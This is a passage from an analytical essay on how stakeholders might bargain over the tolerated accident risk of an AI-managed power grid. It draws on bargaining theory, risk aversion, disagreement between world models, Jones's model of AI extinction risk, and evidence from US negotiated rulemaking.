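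In the grid example, suppose the customers multiply the expected harm by a factor k, so that their gain is 6√x − 6kx, where x is still ε divided by 1 per cent. The factor stands in for a more concave utility function. When k is 1, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a given sum counts as a thousandth of that sum, and when k is 1.5 it counts as 1.5 thousandths.

A customer with a k of 1.5 has a fairly ordinary attitude to losing more than half of what they own. The £600 million of damage in the example could mean that about 3,400 households each lose £175,000 of the £300,000 they own. If a household's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, a common assumption in economics, a loss of that size counts about 1.5 times as much as its value in pounds.

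With s = √x again, the Nash rule picks s = 2/(3k) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks s = 3/(4k). Raising k to 1.5 lowers the tolerated risk under every rule:

| Rule | ε when k = 1 | ε when k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Nash | 0.44% | 0.20% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.56% | 0.25% |
| Maximum sum | 1.00% | 0.79% |

Under every rule except the maximum-sum rule, a 50 per cent increase in the customers' aversion to risk cuts the risk by more than half. Under the Nash rule, the operator's gain falls from £6.67 million to £4.44 million, while the customers' average gain in plain pounds, without the factor k, rises from £1.33 million to £1.48 million.

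The classic disadvantage does not show up here because becoming more risk-averse has two effects, which Li, Sun and colleagues separate in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*. You bargain less well because you are more afraid of a breakdown. But you also put a lower value on a risky deal, and on any risky fallback, which changes how much there is to divide. Your opponent loses only if the amount to divide shrinks by enough to outweigh your weaker bargaining.

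In the grid example, the first effect is tiny. If the region has a million customers, the Nash deal saves each about £4 a year on bills, which is too little for anyone to fear losing, whereas the accident could ruin a household. Plans that give many people a small benefit and risk disaster for a few will often have this structure, so I expect Roth and Rothblum's reversal to matter more for ε than the classic result.

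Li and colleagues find that when one party grows more cautious, the other is most likely to lose if the deal is very risky, the fallback is safe, and the first party carries most of the risk. In their model the parties share risk efficiently, so the party who minds risk least carries most of it. On the grid, however, customers carry the risk of burns because they live under the lines, regardless of how much they mind it.

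### When no deal is risky too

The calculations above assume that customers are perfectly safe without a deal. Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990), in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, studied the case in which the fallback is also uncertain, and the classic result can fail there too.

Suppose the current human-run grid exposes customers to a 0.25 per cent yearly risk of the same accident and gives them none of the savings. Their fallback is now worth −1.5k million pounds instead of zero, so any given plan is a bigger improvement on it. The Nash level rises from 0.44 to 0.60 per cent when k is 1, and from 0.20 to 0.34 per cent when k is 1.5. In both cases, customers accept more risk than they face today in return for cheaper power.

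With a safe fallback, customers who grew more afraid of accidents would push the Nash level of ε towards zero. With the risky fallback, their caution still lowers ε, but never below a third of the present risk, about 0.08 per cent, however large k becomes. The operator takes part of the safety improvement as its own gain by loading the lines more heavily.

If the parties bargain over money instead, the customers' fear can work entirely against them. Suppose the only plan on offer would cut the yearly risk from 0.25 to 0.05 per cent, and the operator can charge for it though it costs the operator nothing. The plan is worth £1.2 million times k to the customers, and the Nash rule splits this evenly, so they pay £600,000 when k is 1 and £900,000 when k is 1.5. Insurance has the same structure, since the contract removes a risk that the client would otherwise bear. Li and colleagues report that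 an insurer who bargains with a client does better when the client is more risk-averse, and that this also holds when the insurer is risk-averse.

In an answer published by Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple argues that decision-makers would find building a safer AI together more acceptable than racing if they could see how the result would be governed to everyone's benefit. He says this case for an international coalition also depends on their believing that even the winner of a race would face a non-trivial chance of existential catastrophe. He is more optimistic than some people that this belief is already widespread.

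Bargaining theory supports the first step, since a frightening fallback makes more deals worth signing. It also suggests that the leader who worries more about the race would concede more to avoid it. In a simple example, two leaders have equal chances of winning a winner-takes-all race, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. To a risk-neutral leader, racing is worth 45 per cent of the prize. To a cautious leader with square-root utility, it is worth only as much as a sure 20 per cent. If they divide the prize by the Nash rule, the cautious leader gets 36 per cent and the risk-neutral leader gets 64. The example treats catastrophe as no worse than losing the race, which is surely too mild, but the direction of the result seems right.

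A dangerous race would also make the coalition's members more tolerant of risk in their own plan. If they expect racing to bring a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a joint plan with a 5 per cent chance can appeal to all of them. The grid customers who accept 0.60 per cent are in a similar position.

### Claiming to be more afraid than you are

Customers can exaggerate k just as they can exaggerate the expected harm. Suppose their true k is 1 and they claim 1.5. The Nash rule then gives 0.20 per cent, and their true gain rises from £1.33 million to £1.48 million. The operator loses £2.22 million, fifteen times what the customers gain from the lie.

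The same lie benefits customers more under Kalai–Smorodinsky. It moves ε from 0.56 to 0.25 per cent, the level that suits truthful customers best, and raises their gain from £1.13 million to £1.50 million. So although this rule treated customers more fairly when the region opened a burns unit, they can exploit it more easily with this particular claim.

People don't always lie in the same direction about their attitude to risk, so a solver can't simply discount what they report. In the division of £1, the cautious person can raise their Nash share from 33p to 50p by pretending to be risk-neutral. Customers negotiating a fee for a safer grid would also want to seem relaxed about accidents. But when they bargain over ε itself, they want to seem frightened, even if the fallback is risky.

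Models of haggling also produce both incentives. Osborne, an economist then at Columbia University, studied a simple bargaining game in which the players are unsure about each other, and found that a player may want to appear more risk-averse than he is. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds that, in the standard model of alternating offers, risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff even when both sides know everything about each other. So even when nobody misrepresents their attitude to risk, the disadvantage of risk aversion in the classic theorem doesn't carry over to every way of negotiating.

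People eliciting risk attitudes could compare what customers say with what they do. If a household says it dreads a large loss but turns down fairly priced fire insurance, there is some reason to doubt its claim. This check is weakest for risks such as a regional disaster, where it matters most. Few people ever make a choice that reveals how they would weigh such a disaster, and nobody can run a trial that makes them live with the result. Some voting rules give people less reason to exaggerate, but they also use less information about how strongly people feel.

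### Which losses a group can share

A group can often take a risk that would be too large for any of its members alone. Robert Wilson developed the general theory in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), which defines a syndicate as a group that makes a decision together and shares the proceeds. He used risk tolerance, the inverse of risk aversion. The more sharply a person's utility curve bends, the lower their risk tolerance. If the members share gains and losses efficiently, the group's risk tolerance is the sum of theirs.

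An example that Li and colleagues use for two bargainers shows how the addition works. Let each person have constant absolute risk aversion r, meaning that their dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. A gamble with normally distributed outcomes and variance σ² then costs that person rσ²/2, in the sense that they would give up this much of the average to be rid of the uncertainty. When two people share the gamble efficiently, the cost to them together is Rσ²/2, where

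1/R = 1/r₁ + 1/r₂.

A person's risk tolerance is 1/r, and when people share a gamble their tolerances add up. Suppose one household has a tolerance of £10,000, another has a tolerance of £30,000, and the gamble has a standard deviation of £10,000. Facing the gamble alone, the first household would pay £5,000 to avoid the uncertainty, and the second would pay about £1,670. If they split the gamble in proportion to their tolerances, with one quarter going to the first and three quarters to the second, they would pay only £1,250 in total to avoid it.

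On the grid, a compensation fund could do the same for property damage. Instead of 3,400 households losing £175,000 each, a million customers would lose £600 each. A household with £300,000 and logarithmic utility weighs a £600 loss at almost exactly its monetary value, so k falls from 1.5 to about 1. Once the solver takes the fund into account, the Nash level rises from 0.20 to 0.44 per cent, so a fund that may have been set up to help victims after an accident more than doubles the probability of the accident.

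That increase would be reasonable if people could lose only money. But an accident that burns down a substation may also kill a lineman, and his neighbours can't divide his death among themselves as they could a financial loss. People can share the risk of dying beforehand, for example by rotating the crews that do dangerous work, but this makes exposure more equal without changing the expected number of deaths. The fund can support the lineman's family, but it gives no reason to reduce the weight that the people at risk put on their own lives. A solver that applies the same k to property and lives would therefore allow more risk to lives because a fund covers property losses.

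Pooling also fails when everyone loses at once. If n households face losses with the same variance σ², and any two losses have correlation ρ, each household's equal share of the pool has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If a million households pool independent losses, almost none of the variance in each household's share remains, but if the losses have a correlation of 0.5, half of it remains however many households join. Dalrymple's programme suggested in its 2024 call that insurance for particular sectors or occupations might soften the unemployment that AI might cause. Such a scheme could work well if the job losses came in one occupation at a time, but much less well if they came everywhere in the same year. Insurance can't cover a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody outside the pool would be left to pay.

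### Accepted risk when everyone is exposed

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, examined this extreme case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, society can use AI for as many years as it likes and then stop. While it does, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, and each year carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction. Someone who cares about the average outcome chooses the number of years T that maximises

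e^(−0.01T) × u(c),

where the first factor is the probability of surviving and u(c) is the utility of being alive with consumption c. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption.

It is best to stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk. With these numbers, that happens once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how sharply utility curves. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, utility approaches a ceiling, so people who are already rich have little to gain from more growth and a great deal to lose.

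| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

The accepted risk falls by a factor of more than seven from the first row to the second, although both rows assume the same growth, danger and initial value of life. Economists regard both values of γ as plausible. Jones also considers an AI that both cures diseases and raises incomes. γ then matters less, because the lives AI saves and the lives it endangers are measured in the same units, and even people with a high γ may accept a substantial risk.

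Jones's model has a single decision-maker, but bargaining is easy to add. Suppose that one stakeholder has a γ of 1 and another has a γ of 2, and that AI goes unused if they disagree. The first would choose to use AI for 40 years and the second for 4.5. The second would rather have no AI than use it for more than about ten years. Under the Nash rule, they would settle on a little over six years, with about a 6 per cent risk of extinction. This is far closer to what the cautious stakeholder wants because, as Roth and Rothblum explained, the deal is a gamble that could leave her much worse off than the fallback. If the fallback were a race with its own risk of extinction, she would lose much of this advantage.

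The calculation also depends heavily on γ, an abstract number that few people could state for themselves. If a stakeholder answered an elicitor's questions slightly differently, her estimated γ could shift from 1 to 2, which would change the extinction risk she appears to accept by almost 30 percentage points.

### Bargaining experiments

Economists have tested some of these predictions on people who bargain for small sums. The early experiments tried to remove the effect of risk attitudes. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes a design in which two players divide 100 lottery tickets. A player with 40 tickets has a 40 per cent chance of winning their own cash prize, and both players get nothing if they fail to agree. Because each player either wins their prize or gets nothing, their expected utility rises in direct proportion to their number of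 tickets, whatever their attitude to risk. The standard theories therefore predict that the size of the prizes makes no difference.

The difference between the prizes had a large effect once players knew about it. Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize tended to get more tickets, which moved the deal towards equal average winnings. A further experiment stated the prizes in chips. Knowing how many chips the other player could win had no such effect unless the players also knew what the chips were worth. In a third experiment, with prizes of $20 and $5, the result depended mostly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both amounts. People seemed to be drawn to divisions they could defend as equal, which economists call focal points.

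Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1985), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, tested risk aversion directly in three experiments. The results gave modest support to both the classic prediction and Roth and Rothblum's exception to it. For the sums involved, focal points influenced the outcomes more than differences in risk aversion did.

In the first study in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014), 48 students at Maastricht University bargained in pairs over a pot of money worth €20 on average. One player would receive a fixed payment, and the other would keep whatever was left. They had four minutes to agree on the payment, before they knew the size of the pot, and both got nothing if they failed. The pot was sometimes exactly €20 and sometimes uncertain. The riskiest version was equally likely to contain €12 or €28.

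The players who carried the risk were compensated for it. The fixed payment averaged less than half of the expected pot, and it fell as the pot became riskier. Players on a fixed payment also got less when they were more risk-averse and more when their opponent was more risk-averse, as the classic result predicts. However, the less risk-averse players profited most from carrying the risk, which the theory did not predict. Embrey and colleagues suggest that opponents, who couldn't see anyone's attitude to risk, paid compensation suited to an average person and so overpaid those who minded risk less. On the grid, a stakeholder group that negotiates on behalf of an "average" customer could make the same mistake in either direction.

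Risk also made agreement harder to reach. Pairs failed to agree nearly 20 per cent of the time over the riskiest pot, compared with 4 per cent when the pot was certain. Embrey and colleagues attribute this to competing ideas of fairness, because one side thought half of the expected pot was fair and the other thought whoever carries the risk deserves more. They conclude that bargaining theories should keep fair compensation for risk partly separate from bargaining power, whereas the Nash rule combines the two in a single product.

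A solver always returns an answer, so it would avoid breakdowns of this kind during the bargaining. The same disagreement could reappear at the final review, where stakeholders can vote a plan down if its ε seems unfair. Focal points might also influence them again there, perhaps because they prefer a round figure such as one in a million to the number the solver computed.

These experiments used small cash prizes, and in the Maastricht study, someone who agreed to split even the riskiest pot equally would still end up with €2 more than with no deal. The closest test of the grid's situation is therefore the work of Murnighan and colleagues, which included deals that could turn out worse than no deal, though no one could lose more than a modest amount of money.

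## When stakeholders disagree about how likely harm is

The operator and its customers have so far accepted the same risk figures, but people who distrust the world model behind a certificate have no reason to accept the certificate's figure. In an answer that Kolly and Segerie published, Dalrymple expects the architecture to collect "even differing world-models" from stakeholders, along with their goals. If the solver calculates each party's expected utility using that party's own model, a plan has a separate ε for each model.

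Suppose the customers think violations are twice as likely as certified, perhaps because they believe the modellers underestimated how often trees fall on the lines. Their gain from a plan becomes 6√x − 12x million pounds, where x is still the certified ε divided by 1 per cent. Customers who trust the certificate but weigh harm with a k of 2 have the same gain. Under the Nash rule, s is now 1/3, so the certified level falls from 0.44 to 0.11 per cent.

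### Facts and values in one number

The solver receives identical numbers in both cases, so any given bargaining rule produces the same plan in both, but the consequences differ. If the customers are right about the trees, the 0.44 per cent plan would have left them £1.33 million worse off than no deal, and bargaining down to 0.11 per cent protected them. If they are wrong, they gain £1.33 million at 0.11 per cent, the same as they would have gained at 0.44, and the operator has given up £3.33 million without benefiting anyone. If k is 2 because of what they stand to lose, nobody has made a mistake. For example, a household with logarithmic utility has a k of about 2 when an accident would take 80 per cent of its wealth.

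A compensation fund could bring that household's k down to nearly 1, but it would not change anyone's estimate of how likely the trees are to cause harm. A survey of the trees might change the customers' estimate, but not how much they dread losing a house. Engineers are best placed to judge how likely the harm is, while households are best placed to judge how much they dread it. If a solver combines the two judgments, neither group has a clear question to decide.

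An elicitor could try to separate stakeholders' probabilities from their utilities. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, someone's choices among a rich enough set of gambles reveal both a unique probability for each event and a utility scale. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, sets aside the well-known complication that an outcome's value may depend on the circumstances in which it occurs. For example, £1,000 may matter more to a family if their street has just burned down, so their bets on a fire would still reflect both how likely they think it is and how much they would need the money. Questions about gambles with agreed odds, such as dice rolls, would help isolate their attitude to risk.

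davidad's draft would store world models and preferences in separate version-control systems, and the one for models would record where people defer to each other and where they "agree to disagree". The information needed to tell the two disputes apart therefore exists until the solver multiplies probability by harm. It would be useful to keep it for the final review. Stakeholders could then see that the bargain gives 0.11 per cent, and that it would give 0.44 if everyone believed the certificate.

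### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Different beliefs can also lead stakeholders to agree when they should not. Suppose the northern and southern districts are considering a new way of loading the lines. Under model 1, the north gains £10 million and the south loses £10 million. Under model 2, the reverse happens. Each district gives 90 per cent probability to the model that favours it, so each expects to gain 0.9 × £10 million − 0.1 × £10 million = £8 million. Both may therefore agree to the change, even though the total gain is zero under either model.

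If the only other plan guarantees each district £7 million, the districts choose the first plan under all four bargaining rules, because each expects £8 million from it. They give up a guaranteed total of £14 million for a plan that only moves money from one district to the other.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. In his example, a poor country considers a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to end the country's old way of life, and they welcome that. The others value the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an outside organisation has no reason either to fund it or to oppose it, because the organisation can take its reasons only from the citizens, and their reasons contradict each other.

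Such cases are common in theory. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, infinitely many of them exist whenever two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order. A policy search that tries many plans is therefore likely to find some of these cases, and the solver will rate them highly.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five in six. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. Gilboa and colleagues say that society can't use the two men's agreement to justify the duel, but they don't say that it must forbid the duel.

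They propose a restricted Pareto condition that applies only when everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome involved. If all members are then indifferent between two options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities and utilities are linear combinations of its members' probabilities and utilities, respectively. Further conditions rule out negative weights, which makes the combined probability an ordinary weighted average.

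With equal weights, the two districts' average belief is 50 per cent for each model. At that probability, the new way of loading the lines has an expected gain of zero for both districts, so the plan worth £7 million to each wins. The theorem concerns a society that adds up utilities, but a solver could use the averaged probability with any rule. If the operator trusts the certificate and the customers believe the risk is twice the certified figure, the average is 1.5 times the certified risk, and the Nash level is 0.20 per cent.

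A later proposal, *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), doesn't require anyone to average beliefs. It assumes that beliefs can be wrong but tastes cannot. It counts an agreement as an improvement if everyone involved prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all gain. For example, a founder who gives her company a 90 per cent chance of success may take money from an investor who gives it 30 per cent. The deal would suit both if they shared either estimate.

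The grid plan at 0.11 per cent passes this test, since both sides gain whether the certificate is right or the customers are. The districts' plan fails because, if both districts gave model 1 the same probability p, the north would expect 20p − 10 and the south 10 − 20p, which can't both be positive. A solver could run the test using only the parties' utilities, without knowing what anyone believes, so nobody can influence the result by misreporting a probability.

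The test excludes bets but not shared mistakes. If both sides wrongly believed that the danger was half what the certificate stated, the Nash rule would choose a risk of 1 per cent, at which the customers would actually gain nothing. The deal would still pass the test, because there is a shared belief that supports it.

Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose a power surge starts a fire if and only if a main breaker and its backup both fail, and each fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other. The operator's engineer finds the main breaker broken, and the customers' expert finds the backup broken, but neither tells the other. Each puts the chance that the next surge starts a fire at 1 per cent, so their average is also 1 per cent, although a fire is certain. Mongin makes the same point with balls drawn from an urn, and Pivato and Tchouante (2024) use it against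 the restricted Pareto condition in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*.

Mongin's example also suggests that stakeholders should share their evidence before the solver runs. An expert who had found nothing wrong would have put the risk at 0.01 per cent, so just by exchanging figures, the two experts could each work out that the other had found a fault. Pivato and Tchouante argue more generally that choosing a group's beliefs is an epistemic problem and weighing its members' welfare is an ethical one, and that no single theorem needs to solve both.

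### Control shifts to whoever predicted better

If the parties have shared their evidence and still disagree, betting can look attractive to all of them. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 each would get from an equal split.

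No policy that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can match this. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, judged by each party's own beliefs, exactly when at every step it maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here P₁ is the probability that the first party's model gave to everything the system has observed so far, and E₁ is the first party's expected utility according to its own updated model. If the models agree, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights stay fixed, which is John Harsanyi's classic result. If they differ, control moves towards the party whose model predicted the observations better. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so it wouldn't apply to the two breaker experts.

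Critch and Russell's formula implies that a stakeholder who correctly warns of a rare event will usually lose influence for a long time, though they don't discuss rare events themselves. Suppose the operator puts the chance of a major fire at 0.1 per cent a year, the customers put it at 1 per cent, and they start with equal weights. After ten years without a fire, the customers' share of the total weight is 48 per cent, and after fifty it is 39 per cent. If a fire comes in the eleventh year, their share rises to 90 per cent. But even if the customers are right, there is a 90 per cent chance that the first ten years pass without a fire.

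In effect, the customers have given up some control if there is no fire in return for more control if there is one. This may be a fair trade if there is still a grid to run afterwards. But if the event they fear would kill them, control afterwards is worth nothing to them, and they would do better to ask for a larger starting weight.

They could also make predictions about smaller events. Suppose dangerous sparks on the lines occur at random at a steady average rate, which their model puts at ten a year and the operator's at five. If ten occur in the first year, the customers' share rises from 50 to 87 per cent without anyone being hurt. A party that can connect its warning to frequent near misses gains influence much sooner than one that can only point to the disaster itself.

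The cake bet fails the no-betting test because, under any shared belief about the colour, Alice and Bob together expect 30 from the bet and 40 from splitting the cake. Critch and Russell have reason to want such deals anyway, because they hope to make a jointly owned AI system attractive to countries that would otherwise race to build their own. Letting each country bet on its own forecasts makes joint ownership look better to all of them. Critch and Russell add that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after the observations settle the bet, but in davidad's draft the losers could vote against the next policy.

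Betting seems harmless when the stake is cake or money, but it is harder to defend when winning means having fewer fires than the other district. Districts that want to bet on their forecasts could use money instead of line loading.

### Keeping every model, and letting the worst one govern

Stakeholders could also keep all their rival models, as Dalrymple's design does with rival scientific theories. The formal tool for this is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that people keep under consideration together. In Dalrymple's version the set is convex, so it also contains every mixture of its members. A proven bound must hold for every distribution in the set. If a plan's risk is 0.1 per cent under one model and 0.2 per cent under another, the worst-case bound is 0.2 per cent.

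Kolly and Segerie give the example of a standard formula for pricing options, which works until a financial crisis that nobody could have assigned a probability to. A credal set can include the crisis without giving it a probability. They concede that credal sets don't help with dangers no one has thought of.

One commenter on davidad's draft explained that the set of models should be wide because a policy with a hidden harmful effect fails if even one model exposes the effect. The set must also be narrow enough for some useful policies to pass, and the commenter thought much of the plan's difficulty lay in meeting both requirements.

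Worst-case bounds have a clear advantage when stakeholders disagree. If the two districts pool their models, each could lose £10 million in the worst case, so neither accepts the plan. More generally, a plan that beats the fallback for everyone under every model in the pool can't depend on a bet, because everyone would still expect to gain if they all believed the same model, whichever it was.

The drawback of worst-case bounds is that the most pessimistic model determines the risk estimate, however many people hold the others. A mixture of two models always gives a risk between theirs, so the highest risk in the set comes from one of the original models. Suppose one household among a million customers brings a model in which violations are twenty times as likely as certified. Averaging it with everyone else's would barely change ε. With worst-case bounds, the solver must use a factor of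 20 for the customers' harm, and the Nash level falls from 0.44 to about 0.001 per cent.

A softer rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and the best case. Pivato and Tchouante use a broad family of preferences that includes this rule. Even with 10 per cent of the weight on the household's model and the rest on the certificate, the Nash level is only about 0.05 per cent. Pivato and Tchouante treat the group's degree of caution about uncertain probabilities as a third problem, separate from its beliefs and its welfare, so on the grid someone would have to choose that 10 per cent weight.

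### Who may add or strike out a model

Because so much depends on one model, stakeholders have strong reasons to fight over which models are on the list. The operator gains from removing pessimistic models, while a rival supplier that wants the plan to fail gains from adding one. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes that unanimity should count only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. The household's model then couldn't block a plan if society found the model unreasonable, but someone would have to make that judgement.

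Past records can settle some cases. Suppose the judges reject a model once the record is less than a twentieth as probable under that model as under the certified one. If a plan certified at 0.44 per cent a year runs without a violation, they would reject the household's model after 34 years, but they couldn't reject the customers' model, which only doubles the risk, for almost 700. A new AI plan has no record at all when the bargaining starts. Years without an accident can't settle a twofold disagreement about a rare event in time to be useful, so the judges would have to look at mechanisms and near misses instead.

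One workable arrangement would let any stakeholder add a model, provided that the model specifies a cause for the extra danger and predicts something people can observe within months. Engineers independent of the operator could then remove it, giving their reasons publicly. They would need to judge the model without considering its effect on ε, which is difficult when everyone knows what that effect is. Keeping or removing the household's model changes the tolerated risk by a factor of 400, whereas switching between the four bargaining rules changed it by a factor of four.

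Whoever writes the models has influence even earlier. The people who review the AI modellers' work can challenge an assumption in a model, but they may not notice a cause of fires that every model omits. The right to add a model is therefore of little use to households without the money or expertise to build one, unless the developer or a public body pays engineers to work for them.

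## What real negotiations over risk have produced

The bargains described so far were calculated for an invented grid. Governments have also negotiated over real hazards with the people exposed to them, when writing American environmental rules and when looking for places to bury nuclear waste. Delegates and voters, rather than a solver, decided the outcomes, and in most cases the authorities had fixed the tolerated level of risk before the talks began.

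### Negotiated rulemaking

An American agency normally drafts a regulation itself, publishes the draft, takes comments and issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, which Congress endorsed in 1990, the agency first convenes a committee of firms, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff to write the draft. Anyone the rule would significantly affect can apply for a seat. The committee works by consensus, which means unanimity unless the members unanimously agree to accept something less. The agency usually publishes the agreed text as its proposal and then follows the ordinary comment procedure.

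If the committee fails, the agency writes the rule alone. That fallback can push parties towards a deal, as it did in a negotiation over the Grand Canyon. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that a coal-fired power plant cut its sulphur emissions by 70 per cent, averaged over thirty days, to improve visibility in the park. Compliance would have cost an estimated $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted 90 per cent, averaged over three hours. As Coglianese (1997) recounts in *Assessing Consensus*, the proposal satisfied neither side, so both had a reason to seek a better one. After two months they settled on 90 per cent, averaged over a full year. A yearly average is much easier to meet than a three-hour one because clean months can offset dirty days.

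The Grand Canyon talks were informal and came after the EPA's proposal, not before it as in the formal procedure. Coglianese counted 67 formal negotiations that federal agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Agencies had completed 35, abandoned 13 and still had 19 pending. The completed ones accounted for 0.07 per cent of all final rules since 1983. Supporters had promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits, and Coglianese tested both claims on the EPA, which had completed twelve of the negotiations.

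Those twelve took an average of 1,013 days from the announcement of the negotiation to the final rule. An earlier study found an average of 1,108 days for the EPA's more substantial rules. The three-month gap disappears when the average includes the three negotiations still pending at the end of 1996.

Philip Harter, who had done more than anyone to develop the procedure, disputed Coglianese's count. According to Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, he argued that Coglianese had got start and end dates wrong and had treated an abandoned negotiation as completed. Harter calculated that negotiation cut the time by about 32 per cent.

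Much of the average depends on two rules. One, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took almost seven years and never reached full consensus because a party walked out. The other, on leaks from chemical equipment, took five years, partly because Congress amended the Clean Air Act. The remaining ten average 781 days, which is 30 per cent below the conventional figure and close to Harter's. But walkouts and new legislation affect conventional rules too, and dropping the slowest cases only from the negotiated side makes negotiation look faster than it is. The evidence seems compatible with negotiation saving a modest amount of time or none.

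Officials and scholars had long repeated that 80 per cent of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced the figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. According to agency and court records, opponents challenged 26 per cent of all EPA rules from 1987 to 1991, and 35 per cent of the significant ones under two major statutes. They challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules.

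Twelve negotiated rules are a small sample. Even if negotiated rules were challenged in court at the ordinary rate of 35 per cent, six or more of the twelve would be challenged about one time in five. The figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that negotiation almost eliminates lawsuits, but they don't show that it makes lawsuits more likely.

Harter replied that none of the challenged rules matched the text the committee had agreed on, so the suits may have been aimed at the agency's later changes. His explanation doesn't cover every suit. In the negotiation over wood furniture coatings, environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other hazardous chemicals, and the parties agreed to list such chemicals in the rule as being "of potential concern". Three chemical trade associations that had no seat on the committee then sued over the list. After the Grand Canyon deal,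 five water and irrigation districts that also had no seat went to court because they expected their electricity to cost more, and they lost.

### Satisfied negotiators

Freeman and Langbein think speed and lawsuits are the wrong things to measure. They care more about whether the people involved find the rule acceptable, which they call its legitimacy benefit.

Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein (1995) interviewed just over 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations over rules, and 79 per cent rated the process positively. They later interviewed about 50 participants in six conventional EPA rulemakings. The negotiators were more satisfied with the final rule, even after adjusting for the type of rule, the interviewee's affiliation and how much their organisation stood to gain. Nearly a fifth of the conventional participants said they had learned nothing new, while none of the negotiators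 said this. Lawsuit rates were about the same for both groups of rules.

Several things weaken this evidence somewhat. Langbein was assessing her own study, with research support from the EPA. Only six of the first-phase interviewees came from the one negotiation that failed to reach consensus, and unhappy negotiators may be concentrated in such failures. Coglianese points out that 85 per cent of negotiators and 76 per cent of conventional participants thought the benefits of taking part at least equalled the costs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants' satisfaction is also weak evidence of what outsiders think, and Freeman and Langbein know of no study that asked outsiders whether they found a negotiated rule legitimate.

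Among participants in the negotiations, 41 per cent of environmental representatives said they had little or no effect on the outcome, compared with 8 per cent of those from general business. Freeman and Langbein reply that conventional rulemaking showed the same disparity. In a later comparison, *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (2002), Langbein found inequality in both procedures and concluded that negotiated rules may have the more unequal outcomes.

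### What the committees bargained over

Most of this bargaining was about how to carry out a rule. In the interviews, 58 per cent of negotiators named compliance and implementation among the issues to be decided, and 31 per cent named the standard itself. "The standard" covered its level, timing or measurement, so fewer than 31 per cent can have bargained over a level of risk. In conventional rulemaking, 39 per cent named compliance and implementation, and 52 per cent named the standard.

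This pattern doesn't prove that people are bad at negotiating levels, because the EPA chose which rules to negotiate and may have settled most disputes about levels itself. Participants also rated the process about one point higher on an eleven-point scale when the standard was one of the main issues than when the main issue was compliance.

The negotiation closest to a bargain over ε concerned drinking water. Suppliers add disinfectants to kill microbes, but the disinfectants react with other substances in the water to form chemicals that may be harmful, so reducing one danger can increase the other. The committee negotiated standards for both, including maximum levels for these chemicals. It also agreed that suppliers should first collect better data on their water. This was probably sensible, since the parties were unsure how large either risk was, but it was slow. The EPA proposed the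 substantive standards in 1994 and had not finished them three years later. By then an environmental group was complaining that the water suppliers' association had retreated from the levels it had agreed to.

In other negotiations, the parties never bargained over the tolerated level of risk. The committee on asbestos in schools worked out how schools should find and manage asbestos, and the final rule did not define a safe level of exposure. An asbestos industry association signed the committee's limited consensus statement and then sued, partly over that omission, but the court upheld the rule.

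Congress had already set the limit for the underground disposal of hazardous waste at zero, since the law allowed "no migration" out of the disposal zone. The parties went to court over what counted as migration. The chemical industry objected to the EPA's inclusion of the movement of hazardous constituents of hazardous waste. An environmental group and an association of waste treatment firms wanted the limit to cover such constituents even when they seeped from waste that was not itself hazardous. If ε were fixed on the grid, stakeholders could similarly argue over which deaths count as violations.

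### Paying for a nuclear waste site

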